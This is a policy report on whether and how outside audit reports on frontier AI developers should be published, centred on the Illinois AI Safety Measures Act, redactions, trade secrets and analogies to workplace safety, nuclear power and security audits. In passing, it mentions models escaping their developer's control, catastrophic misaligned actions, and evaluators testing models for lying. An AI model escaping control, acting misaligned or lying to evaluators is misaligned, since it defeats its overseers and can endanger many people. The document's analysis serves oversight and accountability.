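# Publishing Third-Party Audit Reports on Frontier AI Developers: Deadlines, Visibility and Trade Secrets

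## What is in a frontier AI audit report, and who could read it?

A frontier AI audit report is a signed document in which an outside auditor states whether a company that builds the most powerful AI models met its safety obligations, where it fell short, and how the auditor checked. Outside compliance reviews are routine in banking, aviation and nuclear power but new in AI. In July 2026, Illinois created the first legal duty to commission and publish such a report. The audits start in 2028, so nobody has yet written a report under the law. The closest existing documents are voluntary reviews, many of them by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

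### Developers, frameworks and catastrophic risk

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so a developer can pass the threshold by continuing to train an older model. The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers, those whose gross revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

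Computing power is a rough stand-in for danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), in which several dozen researchers propose an auditing profession for this field, defines the frontier by capability instead. Its definition covers any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art. A company that reached the frontier with little computing power would count under this definition but not in Illinois.

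Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes everyday harms, such as a chatbot giving one patient false medical information, though Brundage and colleagues would include that failure in an auditor's scope too.

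The auditor assesses the developer mainly against its frontier AI framework, the developer's written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) reports that 12 companies had published a framework as of May 2025. Illinois requires the framework to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become dangerous, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the developer's internal use of its models. The developer decides what the framework says on each topic, so two companies could set quite different danger thresholds and both comply.

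### Three documents that readers confuse

| Document | Author | Subject | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, often part of a "model card" or "system card" | The developer | One model, at release | What is the model for, and what risks did its developer find? |
| Outside model test | An independent evaluator | Usually one model | What can the model do, and how does it behave under test? |
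| Audit report | An independent auditor | The company | Did the company follow its protocols and its legal duties? |

A transparency report is the developer's own account. In Illinois, it covers basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

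In an outside test, evaluators put questions or scenarios to a system and analyze its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes tests of capability, for instance in hacking or biology, and tests for bad behavior such as lying. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to be sure the results hold outside the test settings. People also use the word "evaluation" for assessments of a company's safety protocols, which causes some confusion.

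An audit concerns the developer's conduct. If a tester finds that a model gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen, an auditor would want to know whether the developer ran the tests it had promised in its framework before release, who read the result, and whether that person had the authority to stop the launch. Brundage and colleagues divide the work into verification (confirming that a specific claim is true) and evaluation (measuring or analyzing the properties of a system or an organization). The auditors they describe would do both, with access to non-public information.

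Homewood and colleagues also distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. A compliance reviewer checks whether the company did what it promised in its framework, while an adequacy reviewer asks whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, would contain the risk. A company can comply fully with a weak framework, so a clean audit report under a compliance-only regime does not mean the models are safe.

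METR's published reviews mostly assess adequacy. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would enable a catastrophe through misaligned actions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, comes closer to a compliance question. METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A compliance auditor would have to settle that kind of question, since a developer's duties under a framework can depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

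### What the auditor puts in the report

The Illinois Act has the most concrete list of contents:

- a verdict on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior people to run them and given those people real power;
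- the names of everyone who worked on the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
- the methods of the audit and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The Act does not define "substantially" or "material", which gives the auditor considerable discretion. An auditor who thinks a lapse is trivial can leave it out of the report.

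Internal controls are the policies, processes and technical measures a company uses to carry out its promises routinely. In a mock example from Homewood and colleagues, a company's framework includes a promise to keep the safety case, the developer's argument that a model is safe enough to release, accurate after release. That promise is hard to grade as it stands, so the company breaks it into controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no: two team members monitor the safety case, someone reviews the threat models every quarter, and the team meets after each release. The reviewer then tests a random set of controls and notes any deviations.

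Brundage and colleagues would add two items that are not on the Illinois list: a scope section that records what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access by the company, and a stated level of assurance on a four-level scale. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels and can rule out materially significant deception at the highest. Brundage and colleagues place today's best practice at the first level and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. In Illinois, readers should be able to tell from the description of methods whether a verdict rests on interviews or on system logs, but the Act does not require the auditor to state how much confidence that evidence supports. Illinois requires auditors to work to "generally accepted auditing standards", but Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with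 frontier AI development?*, that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of this kind.

### From working papers to summary

A finding can look very different by the time the public sees it. For example, a hypothetical developer might promise in its framework to review its threat models (scenarios of how someone could misuse its systems) every quarter, then skip a quarter.

The finding starts in the auditor's working papers, which are the notes, interview records and test results behind the report. For this finding, they might include a team leader's remark that everyone was busy with a launch and a reference to an internal ticket. Homewood and colleagues rate the confidentiality of such evidence as low for organization charts, medium for board minutes and staff interviews, and high for system logs and model evaluation results. Illinois lets developers restrict copying and note-taking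 and require the auditor to read documents on the premises, so the working papers can contain less than the auditor saw.

The auditor then writes a draft. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the company a controlled opportunity to correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions, with its responses on record. The audit provisions of the Illinois Act do not cover this stage, and material can be dropped without any record. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that the evaluators set a relatively high bar for which redactions to contest, and that they sometimes held back an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to their core assessment. Leaving out such claims may be sound editing, but a list of redactions would not show the omissions.

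The signed, unredacted report is the complete version. In the invented case, it would identify the threat model, the missing quarter, the launch and the person responsible. Brundage and colleagues set a demanding test for this version. Another auditor with the report and the same access should be able to reproduce the key steps and reach similar conclusions.

The developer makes the redacted report by removing passages from the unredacted report, and adds a statement of redactions describing what kind of material it removed and why. The commercial reason for removing material is usually that it is a trade secret. Under the U.S. Code (2021), nearly any financial, business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets certain conditions. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, sets these out in three steps: the information is not generally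 known or readily ascertainable by proper means, its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has independent economic value because it is secret. A training method meets this test more easily than the fact that a meeting was missed.

Confidential business information is a broader category than trade secrets. It covers any commercial information that a company keeps private, which might include a release schedule. The difference matters in Illinois, where the clause on how auditors must handle documents includes both terms, but the clause on redactions lists trade secrets, security and legal grounds, and omits confidential business information.

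The high-level summary comes last, and the developer writes it. It might describe the skipped review as "one deviation in the schedule of risk reviews, since corrected". Homewood and colleagues expect readers to suspect cherry-picking in any summary and suggest that the reviewer could write it instead. Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish a summary, with the auditor's attestation that it is fair.

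The public version of an audit report can leave out much of what is in the full one, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed on November 5, 2026. The report studied how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research and was not a compliance audit. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that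 the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

### Four possible audiences

The narrowest audience for an audit report is the developer's board alone. Homewood and colleagues point to the nuclear industry, where the results of peer reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators stay confidential, though a plant may disclose that a review took place. Staff may speak more openly to a reviewer when the results are confidential, but outsiders learn almost nothing.

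A company can also show the report to chosen customers or insurers under a non-disclosure agreement. Technology companies already do this with security audits. They advertise the certificate but show the report only to people who sign an agreement. A hospital that wants to process patient records with a model can use the detail in the report, as can an insurer setting a premium.

Unlike a customer, a regulator can compare companies and compel changes. But any member of the public can request government records under freedom-of-information laws, so legislators write exemptions for sensitive classes of record. The Illinois exemptions cover unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers held by the state's emergency management agency or its attorney general. Homewood and colleagues also warn that a company that shares detailed results with a regulator may start to censor itself.

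The public is the widest audience, and it includes rival developers and would-be attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) bases the company's case for outside evaluators on this. Because some safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, the company gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

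Brundage and colleagues propose three versions of the report. The board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies would get a lightly redacted one, and the public would get a standardized summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. Even the most open approach that Homewood and colleagues outline would publish only a summary, with detailed results going privately to key stakeholders. Illinois lawmakers went further and required publication of the report itself, with redactions.

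Where no law applies, the contract determines what an evaluator can publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of outside evaluators at Anthropic. Those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. Those in the upper two tiers do not, but the company can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge publicly.

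Any publication rule must therefore specify which version each audience receives, and when. Timing matters because AI systems change constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and by then the developer may have replaced the model the auditor examined.

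## Should audit reports be public at all?

Illinois lawmakers decided in SB 315 that the public should see the auditor's report itself, with some passages removed, and hardly anyone objected. The trade groups that opposed the bill objected to making developers commission an audit at all. Two of them wrote to the governor asking for a veto, and neither discussed whether the report should be public. The arguments about publication come mostly from researchers, and the best evidence comes from workplace safety, nuclear power and computer security.

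There are four broad positions. A law can require the developer to publish everything except true secrets, to publish a summary and give the full report to a regulator, or to give the report only to a regulator. It can also leave disclosure to the developer.

### Who wants what

Illinois is the main example of the most open position. The Illinois General Assembly lets a developer remove only what it must for trade secrecy, security or legal reasons, and everything else becomes public. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms. Homewood and colleagues say a detailed public report could give the company a strong reason to comply, let readers look up the part that concerns them (such as data privacy), and help other developers learn from the findings, although they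 stop short of recommending such a report.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which will probably both have to publish such reports, backed the Illinois bill. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". On the day the Illinois House passed it, OpenAI also released a voluntary governance framework designed to fit the laws of Illinois, California and New York. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that Anthropic also supported the bill, and WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* names Anthropic among those who asked for amendments. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has since endorsed mandatory outside reviews at the federal level.

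OpenAI praised the law as a whole, though, so it may not like every clause. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November report, which suggests that the company has a broad idea of what counts as secret.

Brundage and colleagues prefer to publish a summary and limit who sees the full report. They argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust in frontier developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. A trustworthy auditor would see those details and publish a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Their plan does not guarantee that any regulator would receive the full report. The paper has nearly 50 authors, and only Brundage is on record as endorsing every claim in it.

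Because Homewood and colleagues wrote about voluntary reviews, they let the company choose among three levels of disclosure. The most cautious is to acknowledge only that a review took place. The next is to publish the overall result and share a summary privately with business customers, industry bodies and government. The most open is to publish the summary. The choice depends on how the company weighs the risk of leaks against the assurance that outsiders would gain.

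The clearest model for a regulator-only rule is in the Illinois Act, in a provision unrelated to audits. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large frontier developer must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The agency and the attorney general must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. The Act gives no reason for treating them differently from audit reports. One plausible reason is that a summary could describe a model that rivals do not know exists. Homewood and colleagues see some merit in giving government more detail than the public gets, because officials would understand the companies better and could vouch for the reliability of the reviews, roughly as they do after examining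 banks.

The trade groups' requests would give developers control over disclosure, though the groups never explicitly ask for that. With no duty to commission an audit, each company would decide whether to have one and what to tell people about it.

In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) testified for NetChoice, which lobbies for internet companies, that auditors would have to apply undefined terms. They would have to decide, for example, whether "meaningful" oversight requires a human to review every decision an AI system makes or only every tenth, and whether a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe is reasonable or only 0.01 percent. She argued that an audit on such terms would be "theater". In a June letter under the same title, Bos (2026) asked Governor JB Pritzker to veto the bill or at least strike the audit duty, and warned that companies would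 risk penalties of up to $3 million for failing to do something impossible.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wanted Illinois to study independent audits before requiring them. Its *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) cites Virginia as a model, where lawmakers told a state department to examine whether independent verification of AI systems is feasible before they required any. CCIA wanted Illinois to find out whether qualified auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how the state would hold them accountable, and whether it should license them. CTA, which represents consumer-technology companies, complained about the shortage of auditors. CNHI reports that a witness for TechNet, another industry group, told a committee that the state would be asking private actors for "highly subjective determinations". The NYU Stern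 Center counts Chamber of Progress among those who considered the audit duty premature. The industry had more success in New York, where a similar duty was dropped from the RAISE Act after months of negotiation.

These objections to the audit also affect the case for publishing the report. If nobody can say what a competent audit looks like, publication puts a verdict of unknown quality in front of many more people. But outsiders can spot a thin audit only if they can read the report, and the Illinois report must describe the methods used. The objections are also partly about time. Illinois lawmakers had already moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028 before the June letters, which gives auditors a little longer to agree on standards.

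### What publication should change

The simplest argument for publication is that somebody has to check the auditor, because the developer chooses and pays them. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors may go easy on a large client they want to keep, and that the temptation is probably worse for a small firm, which can depend on one client for much of its revenue. An outside expert who reads the report might notice that the auditor accepted weak evidence. After a few years, readers could compare reports and see which auditors never report problems.

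Brundage and colleagues doubt that public documents can support that kind of checking, because they rarely contain enough detail. Redactions make it harder still, since a reader can't test a report's reasoning when the evidence has been removed. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modeled on the body that oversees US accounting firms, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for studies of audit quality and publish the results. A body with access to complete reports could check far more than the public can. CCIA is right that no established oversight of this kind exists, so for now public readers are the only outside check that Illinois has arranged.

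Publication should also let people act on what they learn. A hospital might choose another supplier, an insurer might raise a premium, and a researcher might turn down a job. Rival developers are an important audience too. Homewood and colleagues point out that some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released. If a developer could see that its rivals were keeping their promises, it might feel less pressure to release a model before testing it properly. But a report that shows a rival cutting corners gives other developers an excuse to do the same.

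Third, publishing audit reports makes false claims easier to expose. Illinois forbids a large frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company says in a press release that it tests every model before internal use, but its published audit report records two models that it did not test. A journalist could compare the two documents, and the company would struggle to plead good faith because it had received the report. An auditor's summary could allow the same comparison if it had to list every deviation.

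Nobody has measured any of these effects on AI developers, and nobody can measure them under the Illinois duty before 2028. The best evidence that publicity deters violations comes from US workplace safety. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces, began issuing press releases about violators whose penalties reached $40,000 (Johnson 2022, slides).

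That threshold created something close to an experiment. A factory with a penalty of $39,000 is probably much like one with a penalty of $41,000, but only the second should get a press release. Since it is close to chance which side of the line a factory falls on, a researcher can compare what happens afterwards around each kind of factory and attribute the difference to the publicity. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this design to study other workplaces that had only read about the violation, and found that they improved their compliance substantially and had fewer injuries. Duke University, where Johnson worked, puts the improvement in compliance at 73 percent after a press release to the local newspaper. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same result without the publicity.

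Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved because they feared costly responses from their workers. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and the decline of local newspapers could therefore reduce the effect, though Johnson thinks social media might partly replace them. Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, was more skeptical. He told Safety+Health, in *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, that a press release might have a short-term impact but that he did not see it lasting. He also objected that a company with one large penalty got publicity but one with a hundred small violations did not.

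The figure of 210 inspections does not apply directly to AI. OSHA oversees millions of workplaces and can visit only a small fraction each year, so a press release reaches many employers who may never meet an inspector. In Illinois, an auditor will visit every large frontier developer every year, and there are only a handful. Most of the benefit in Johnson's study came from deterring neighboring employers, and a frontier developer has few peers to deter. There will also never be enough AI companies on either side of a threshold to repeat the study with them.

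OSHA's press release also differs from an AI audit report. It was a short government statement about a serious violation that carried a large fine. An AI audit report will be a long document by an auditor the company pays, with passages missing, and in most years most of it will probably be favorable. In his slides, Johnson gives a reason for publicizing only the bad cases: they stand out, and the press is more likely to cover them. His study is therefore good evidence for publicizing violations but little evidence on whether the rest of the report should be public. A short notice of each material deviation might deter as well as the full text.

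The effect could be stronger in AI in one respect. Skilled researchers are scarce and can move to a competitor, and national newspapers follow the leading developers closely. If companies comply because they fear how their workers will react, these developers have more reason to comply than the average factory. This is an untested inference from Johnson's mechanism.

### Candor, and the example of nuclear power

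The most serious argument against publication is that people will tell the auditor less. An engineer who knows her remark about a rushed test could end up in a newspaper may decide not to make it. If enough colleagues do the same, the public gets a worse report.

Homewood and colleagues give several reasons why staff censor themselves. Employees fear retaliation from managers or coworkers, and they want to protect their pay, which at an AI company may depend on a model's release or the company's valuation. They also worry about breaking confidentiality agreements or creating a record that the company knew of a danger and did nothing. Some may move sensitive conversations to channels that keep no record.

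Publication makes only some of this worse. The engineer who fears her manager is no safer if the report is confidential, because her managers will read the full version anyway. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, anonymous surveys and strong protection for whistleblowers, which would help her whether or not the report is public. Auditors can also write up a finding without revealing who told them. Illinois requires the report to name the people who carried out the audit, but not the people they interviewed.

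The company's fear is harder to deal with. Managers who expect bad publicity can prepare staff for interviews, hand over documents slowly and dispute every request. Giving reports only to a regulator might not fix this, since a regulator can take action against a company that a newspaper cannot, and Homewood and colleagues expect some self-censorship there too. Anyone who wants the most candor should probably argue for full confidentiality and then explain why outsiders should trust the result.

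Nuclear power is the usual example of confidential reviews that work. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 1991, GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, described INPO's purpose as helping the utilities run their plants more safely. INPO sends teams of experienced people, some of them from other plants, to inspect a plant and talk to its staff. It shares the findings with the plant's managers but not with the public. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* was the first detailed account of how nuclear safety changed after the accident, and its publisher calls the result a "surprising success" for self-regulation.

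But INPO has always worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the same plants, writes binding standards, sends its own inspectors and fines violators, as GAO describes. The NRC also makes most of its inspection reports public. The industry therefore has both a private system in which staff can talk frankly and a public one that can punish. There is also no comparison group, because every American plant got new rules, training and equipment at the same time after the accident. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO, let alone from its confidentiality. Johnson's study is much stronger evidence about deterrence than INPO's record is about candor.

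The example only partly applies to AI. The title of Rees's book refers to a belief among nuclear operators that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. AI developers may share a similar interest in avoiding a catastrophe. However, most American utilities in INPO's early years had regional monopolies, so a plant manager lost little by showing a visiting engineer what had gone wrong. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and staff, and none of them would let a rival's engineers read its system logs. The United States also has no equivalent of the NRC for AI. A confidential audit could therefore be an AI company's only inspection, and INPO's record doesn't show how that would work.

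### Attackers, lawsuits and bland reports

A published report might help people who want to steal a model or misuse it. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to access the banking data of Capital One's customers. That case shows the risk of giving reviewers access, but it has no bearing on publication, because the insider did not need a published report. Publication carries a narrower risk, which is that a reader might learn of a weakness the company has not yet fixed. Illinois allows the developer to redact such passages, and to describe the redaction vaguely if a precise description would reveal the weakness. A clever reader may still learn something from where the gaps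 are, but redaction answers this objection to publication better than it answers the others.

Lawsuits are another worry. Homewood and colleagues note that a review can help to prove negligence if it shows that a company knew about a potential harm and failed to respond. A confidential report carries this risk too, since American courts can order the parties in a lawsuit to hand over documents. A review run by a law firm may be protected, because communications between lawyers and clients are privileged, but it is of little use to the public. Publication adds to the risk by letting injured people know that the record exists, though for them this is an argument in favor of publishing. WTTW News reports that the amendments to the Illinois bill clarified that the bill creates no civil liability. That presumably rules out new grounds for private lawsuits, but it may not stop someone from using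 a report as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

An auditor can also report a violation by mistake, and publishing that report does damage that keeping it confidential would not. The usual solution is to let the company correct factual errors before the report is final, but this also lets its lawyers dispute everything else in the report.

A related complaint is that public reports will be bland. An auditor who writes for the public, about a client who reads every draft, has good reason to prefer statements that nobody can object to. METR, a nonprofit with a reputation for independence, has admitted to leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend. A commercial auditor may well give in to this pressure sooner. Redaction does not solve this problem, because the auditor never wrote the omitted claims down.

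Legislators can make public reports less bland by specifying their contents, as Illinois does, and auditors can do so by grading specific controls, since it is hard to be vague about whether a company held a meeting. But a yes-or-no checklist gives an experienced auditor no place to record a suspicion that the meetings were a formality. Criticisms can also be published later, and the overseer of US accounting firms holds some back to give a firm time to fix the problem. The EU's mandatory audits of large online platforms can help show how bland published reports become in practice. Developers may also claim a constitutional right not to publish, which is for the courts to decide regardless of the practical consequences.

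### Two reports from one security audit

In computer security, auditors routinely issue different reports for different readers. Companies that store or process data for others often hire an accounting firm to examine their controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The firm can issue a System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 report for a restricted group of readers and a SOC 3 report for everyone. The most informative SOC 2 report is a Type 2, in which the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

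| | SOC 2 (Type 2) | SOC 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | The company, its customers and others with enough knowledge to understand it, usually under a non-disclosure agreement | Anyone |
| Auditor's opinion | Yes | Yes |
| Management's own statement about its controls | Yes | Yes |
| Description of the system | Detailed | Brief |
| Each test and its result | Yes | No |

Suppose an auditor checks whether a company closes departing employees' accounts on time and finds that two out of 25 were closed late. The SOC 2 report lists the test and the two exceptions, and a customer's security team can ask what happened. If the auditor decides that the lapses don't undermine the controls as a whole, the company still gets a clean opinion, and readers of the SOC 3 report don't learn about the lapses.

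This arrangement answers several of the objections. The auditor can be frank in the long report because only a limited group will read it, and attackers learn little from the short one. The auditor also signs the opinion in both, which makes the public version more trustworthy than a summary by the company. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer writes the high-level summary, though readers can compare it with the redacted report. Restricted sharing is already familiar to frontier developers, since Anthropic and OpenAI share some security documents with selected parties under non-disclosure agreements, according to Homewood and colleagues.

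SOC reports have weaknesses that matter more in AI. They are voluntary, so a company that receives a bad opinion can choose not to issue a public version, and a law would have to remove that choice. They also depend on common criteria, which let a customer assume that two clean opinions mean roughly the same thing. Frontier AI auditors have no such criteria yet, so the public would learn much less from a bare opinion.

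The biggest difference is who reads the full report. A bank that buys cloud storage has its own money at stake, employs people who understand the report and can take its business elsewhere. Its self-interest protects everyone who relies on it. Catastrophic risks fall mostly on people who have never bought anything from the developer and have no way to demand a confidential copy. Someone else, most obviously a regulator, would have to read the full report for them. Illinois, however, requires the developer to send only the redacted version to the state agency and attorney general, and any access they request is subject to the same redactions.

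## What must be published under the Illinois law?

Section 10(d) of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Public Act 104-0538) requires a large frontier developer to publish two documents on its website each year: the auditor's report, with redactions, and a high-level summary of the findings. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on July 6, 2026 (Carson, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Much of the rest of the Act follows a template that California and New York had already used. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the mandatory audit first among the features Illinois added.

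### Who must publish, and from when

The Act applies to large frontier developers wherever they are based. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the Act covers any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, which in practice means every major one. The text names no companies, but Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) identifies Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the likely targets.

The public should know before 2028 which companies' audit reports to expect. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. The agency must publish a list of the companies that have filed, which anyone can later compare with the published audit reports. A company that wrongly believes it is below the threshold for a large frontier developer would be missing from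 both.

The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year's revenue. If a company has already trained a frontier model and its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it would qualify on January 1, 2029, and its audit duty would begin on April 1, 2029. Once the duty begins, a company must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public report could appear well into 2028 or later.

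The first audits may also have little to examine. The duty to write and follow a frontier AI framework starts on the same day as the audit duty, and the Act does not say what period an audit must cover. An auditor who started work in January 2028 would have only a few weeks of conduct to compare with the framework. The clauses on transparency reports and misleading statements have no start date of their own, so they presumably apply from January 1, 2027, when the Act takes effect. However, the law firm Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists transparency reports under 2028.

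### What the auditor checks

The audit covers compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10 and not the whole Act. Under section 10, a large frontier developer must:

- write, publish and follow a framework, and review it at least once a year;
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model;
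- send the agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework;
- describe and justify the redactions in the documents it publishes;
- commission the annual audit and publish the report.

Because section 10 requires the developer to publish the audit report, every auditor after the first should check whether and when the developer published the previous year's report. If a developer published its 2028 report three months late, the auditor could note the delay in the 2029 report.

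The audit does not cover section 15, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or section 20, which protects whistleblowers. Clark Hill's *Illinois AI Safety Measures Act* describes the audit as covering compliance with the Act, a broader scope than the text gives it. The framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor would probably look at that process. But a company could follow its process and still fail to tell the state about an incident, and nothing in section 10 clearly requires the auditor to report that failure.

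The Act is stricter about any federal substitute. Section 17 lets a developer comply with a federal law instead if the agency has designated that law as close enough to the Illinois Act. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits of both catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting, and those requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the ones in Illinois. Section 17 does not mention publication, so the agency would have to decide whether a federal audit with a confidential report was equivalent.

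The developer picks the auditor, but the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The Act does not require the developer to change auditors periodically or to get a state body's approval for its choice.

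The auditor must include seven items in the report. Three are findings on compliance, deviations and internal controls. The other four, which include the methods and any conflicts of interest, help readers decide how far to trust those findings.

For each material deviation, the auditor must also give the "rationale", which presumably means the developer's reason for it. For example, if a company skipped a quarterly review of its threat models because the team was preparing a launch, the auditor should report that reason. The auditor must also include any recommendations for improvement, but the Act does not require the developer to follow or respond to them.

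### Thirty days to publish

The developer must publish both documents within 30 days of receiving the report. If the report arrives on September 15, 2028, the deadline is October 15. The developer must also send the redacted report to the agency and the attorney general. Clark Hill reads the 30-day deadline as applying to this step too, which fits the grammar because both duties are in the same sentence. The publication must be conspicuous, but the Act does not define that word.

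Under the text of this clause, the public and the state receive the same redacted report. Law-firm summaries can mislead on this point. Shumaker, for example, tells clients that developers publish redacted summaries and share full reports with the state. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the clause correctly.

The auditor delivers its report to the developer, and the Act neither requires nor expressly permits the auditor to publish anything. The developer may also bind the auditor to confidentiality, so an auditor who saw that the developer had posted nothing, or had posted a distorted summary, might not be free to say so publicly. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed METR to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. An auditor in Illinois would have to negotiate a similar right with a developer that could hire someone else.

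### A summary in the developer's own words

The summary must be a "high-level summary of the audit findings", but the Act does not set its length, list required contents or require the auditor to approve it. The main safeguard against a flattering summary is therefore the ban on misleading statements in section 10(f), and many journalists and customers will probably read only the summary.

The ban covers a large frontier developer's claims about its framework. It also covers any frontier developer's claims about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The good-faith exception applies to both kinds of claims.

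Suppose an auditor finds that a company substantially complied, with two material deviations. The company used a powerful model internally before finishing a risk assessment that its framework required, and it published a transparency report two weeks after releasing a model instead of on the same day. The company could describe this result in several ways.

| Sentence in the summary | Is it true? | Does section 10(f) forbid it? |
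|---|---|---|
| "The auditor found that we followed our framework without exception." | No | Almost certainly |
| "The auditor found that we substantially complied with the law." | Yes, but it omits both deviations | Unclear |
| "We published every transparency report on time." | No | Perhaps not |

A careful lawyer would choose the sentence about substantial compliance. The attorney general could argue that readers would take it to mean the audit found no problems. The company could answer that the deviations are in the redacted report on the same website, but this answer is weaker if the company has blacked out the relevant passage. It could also claim that it acted in good faith because the deviations were minor. But the auditor only has to list material deviations, so the company would have to explain why it left out something its own auditor considered important.

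The false sentence about transparency reports shows a gap in the ban, because it concerns a deadline in the Act and not the company's framework. To use section 10(f), the attorney general would have to argue that the sentence was about the company's management of catastrophic risk. The attorney general may also be able to use the penalty clause, which covers a failure to publish "a compliant document". A summary that contradicts the audit report is arguably not a summary of the findings.

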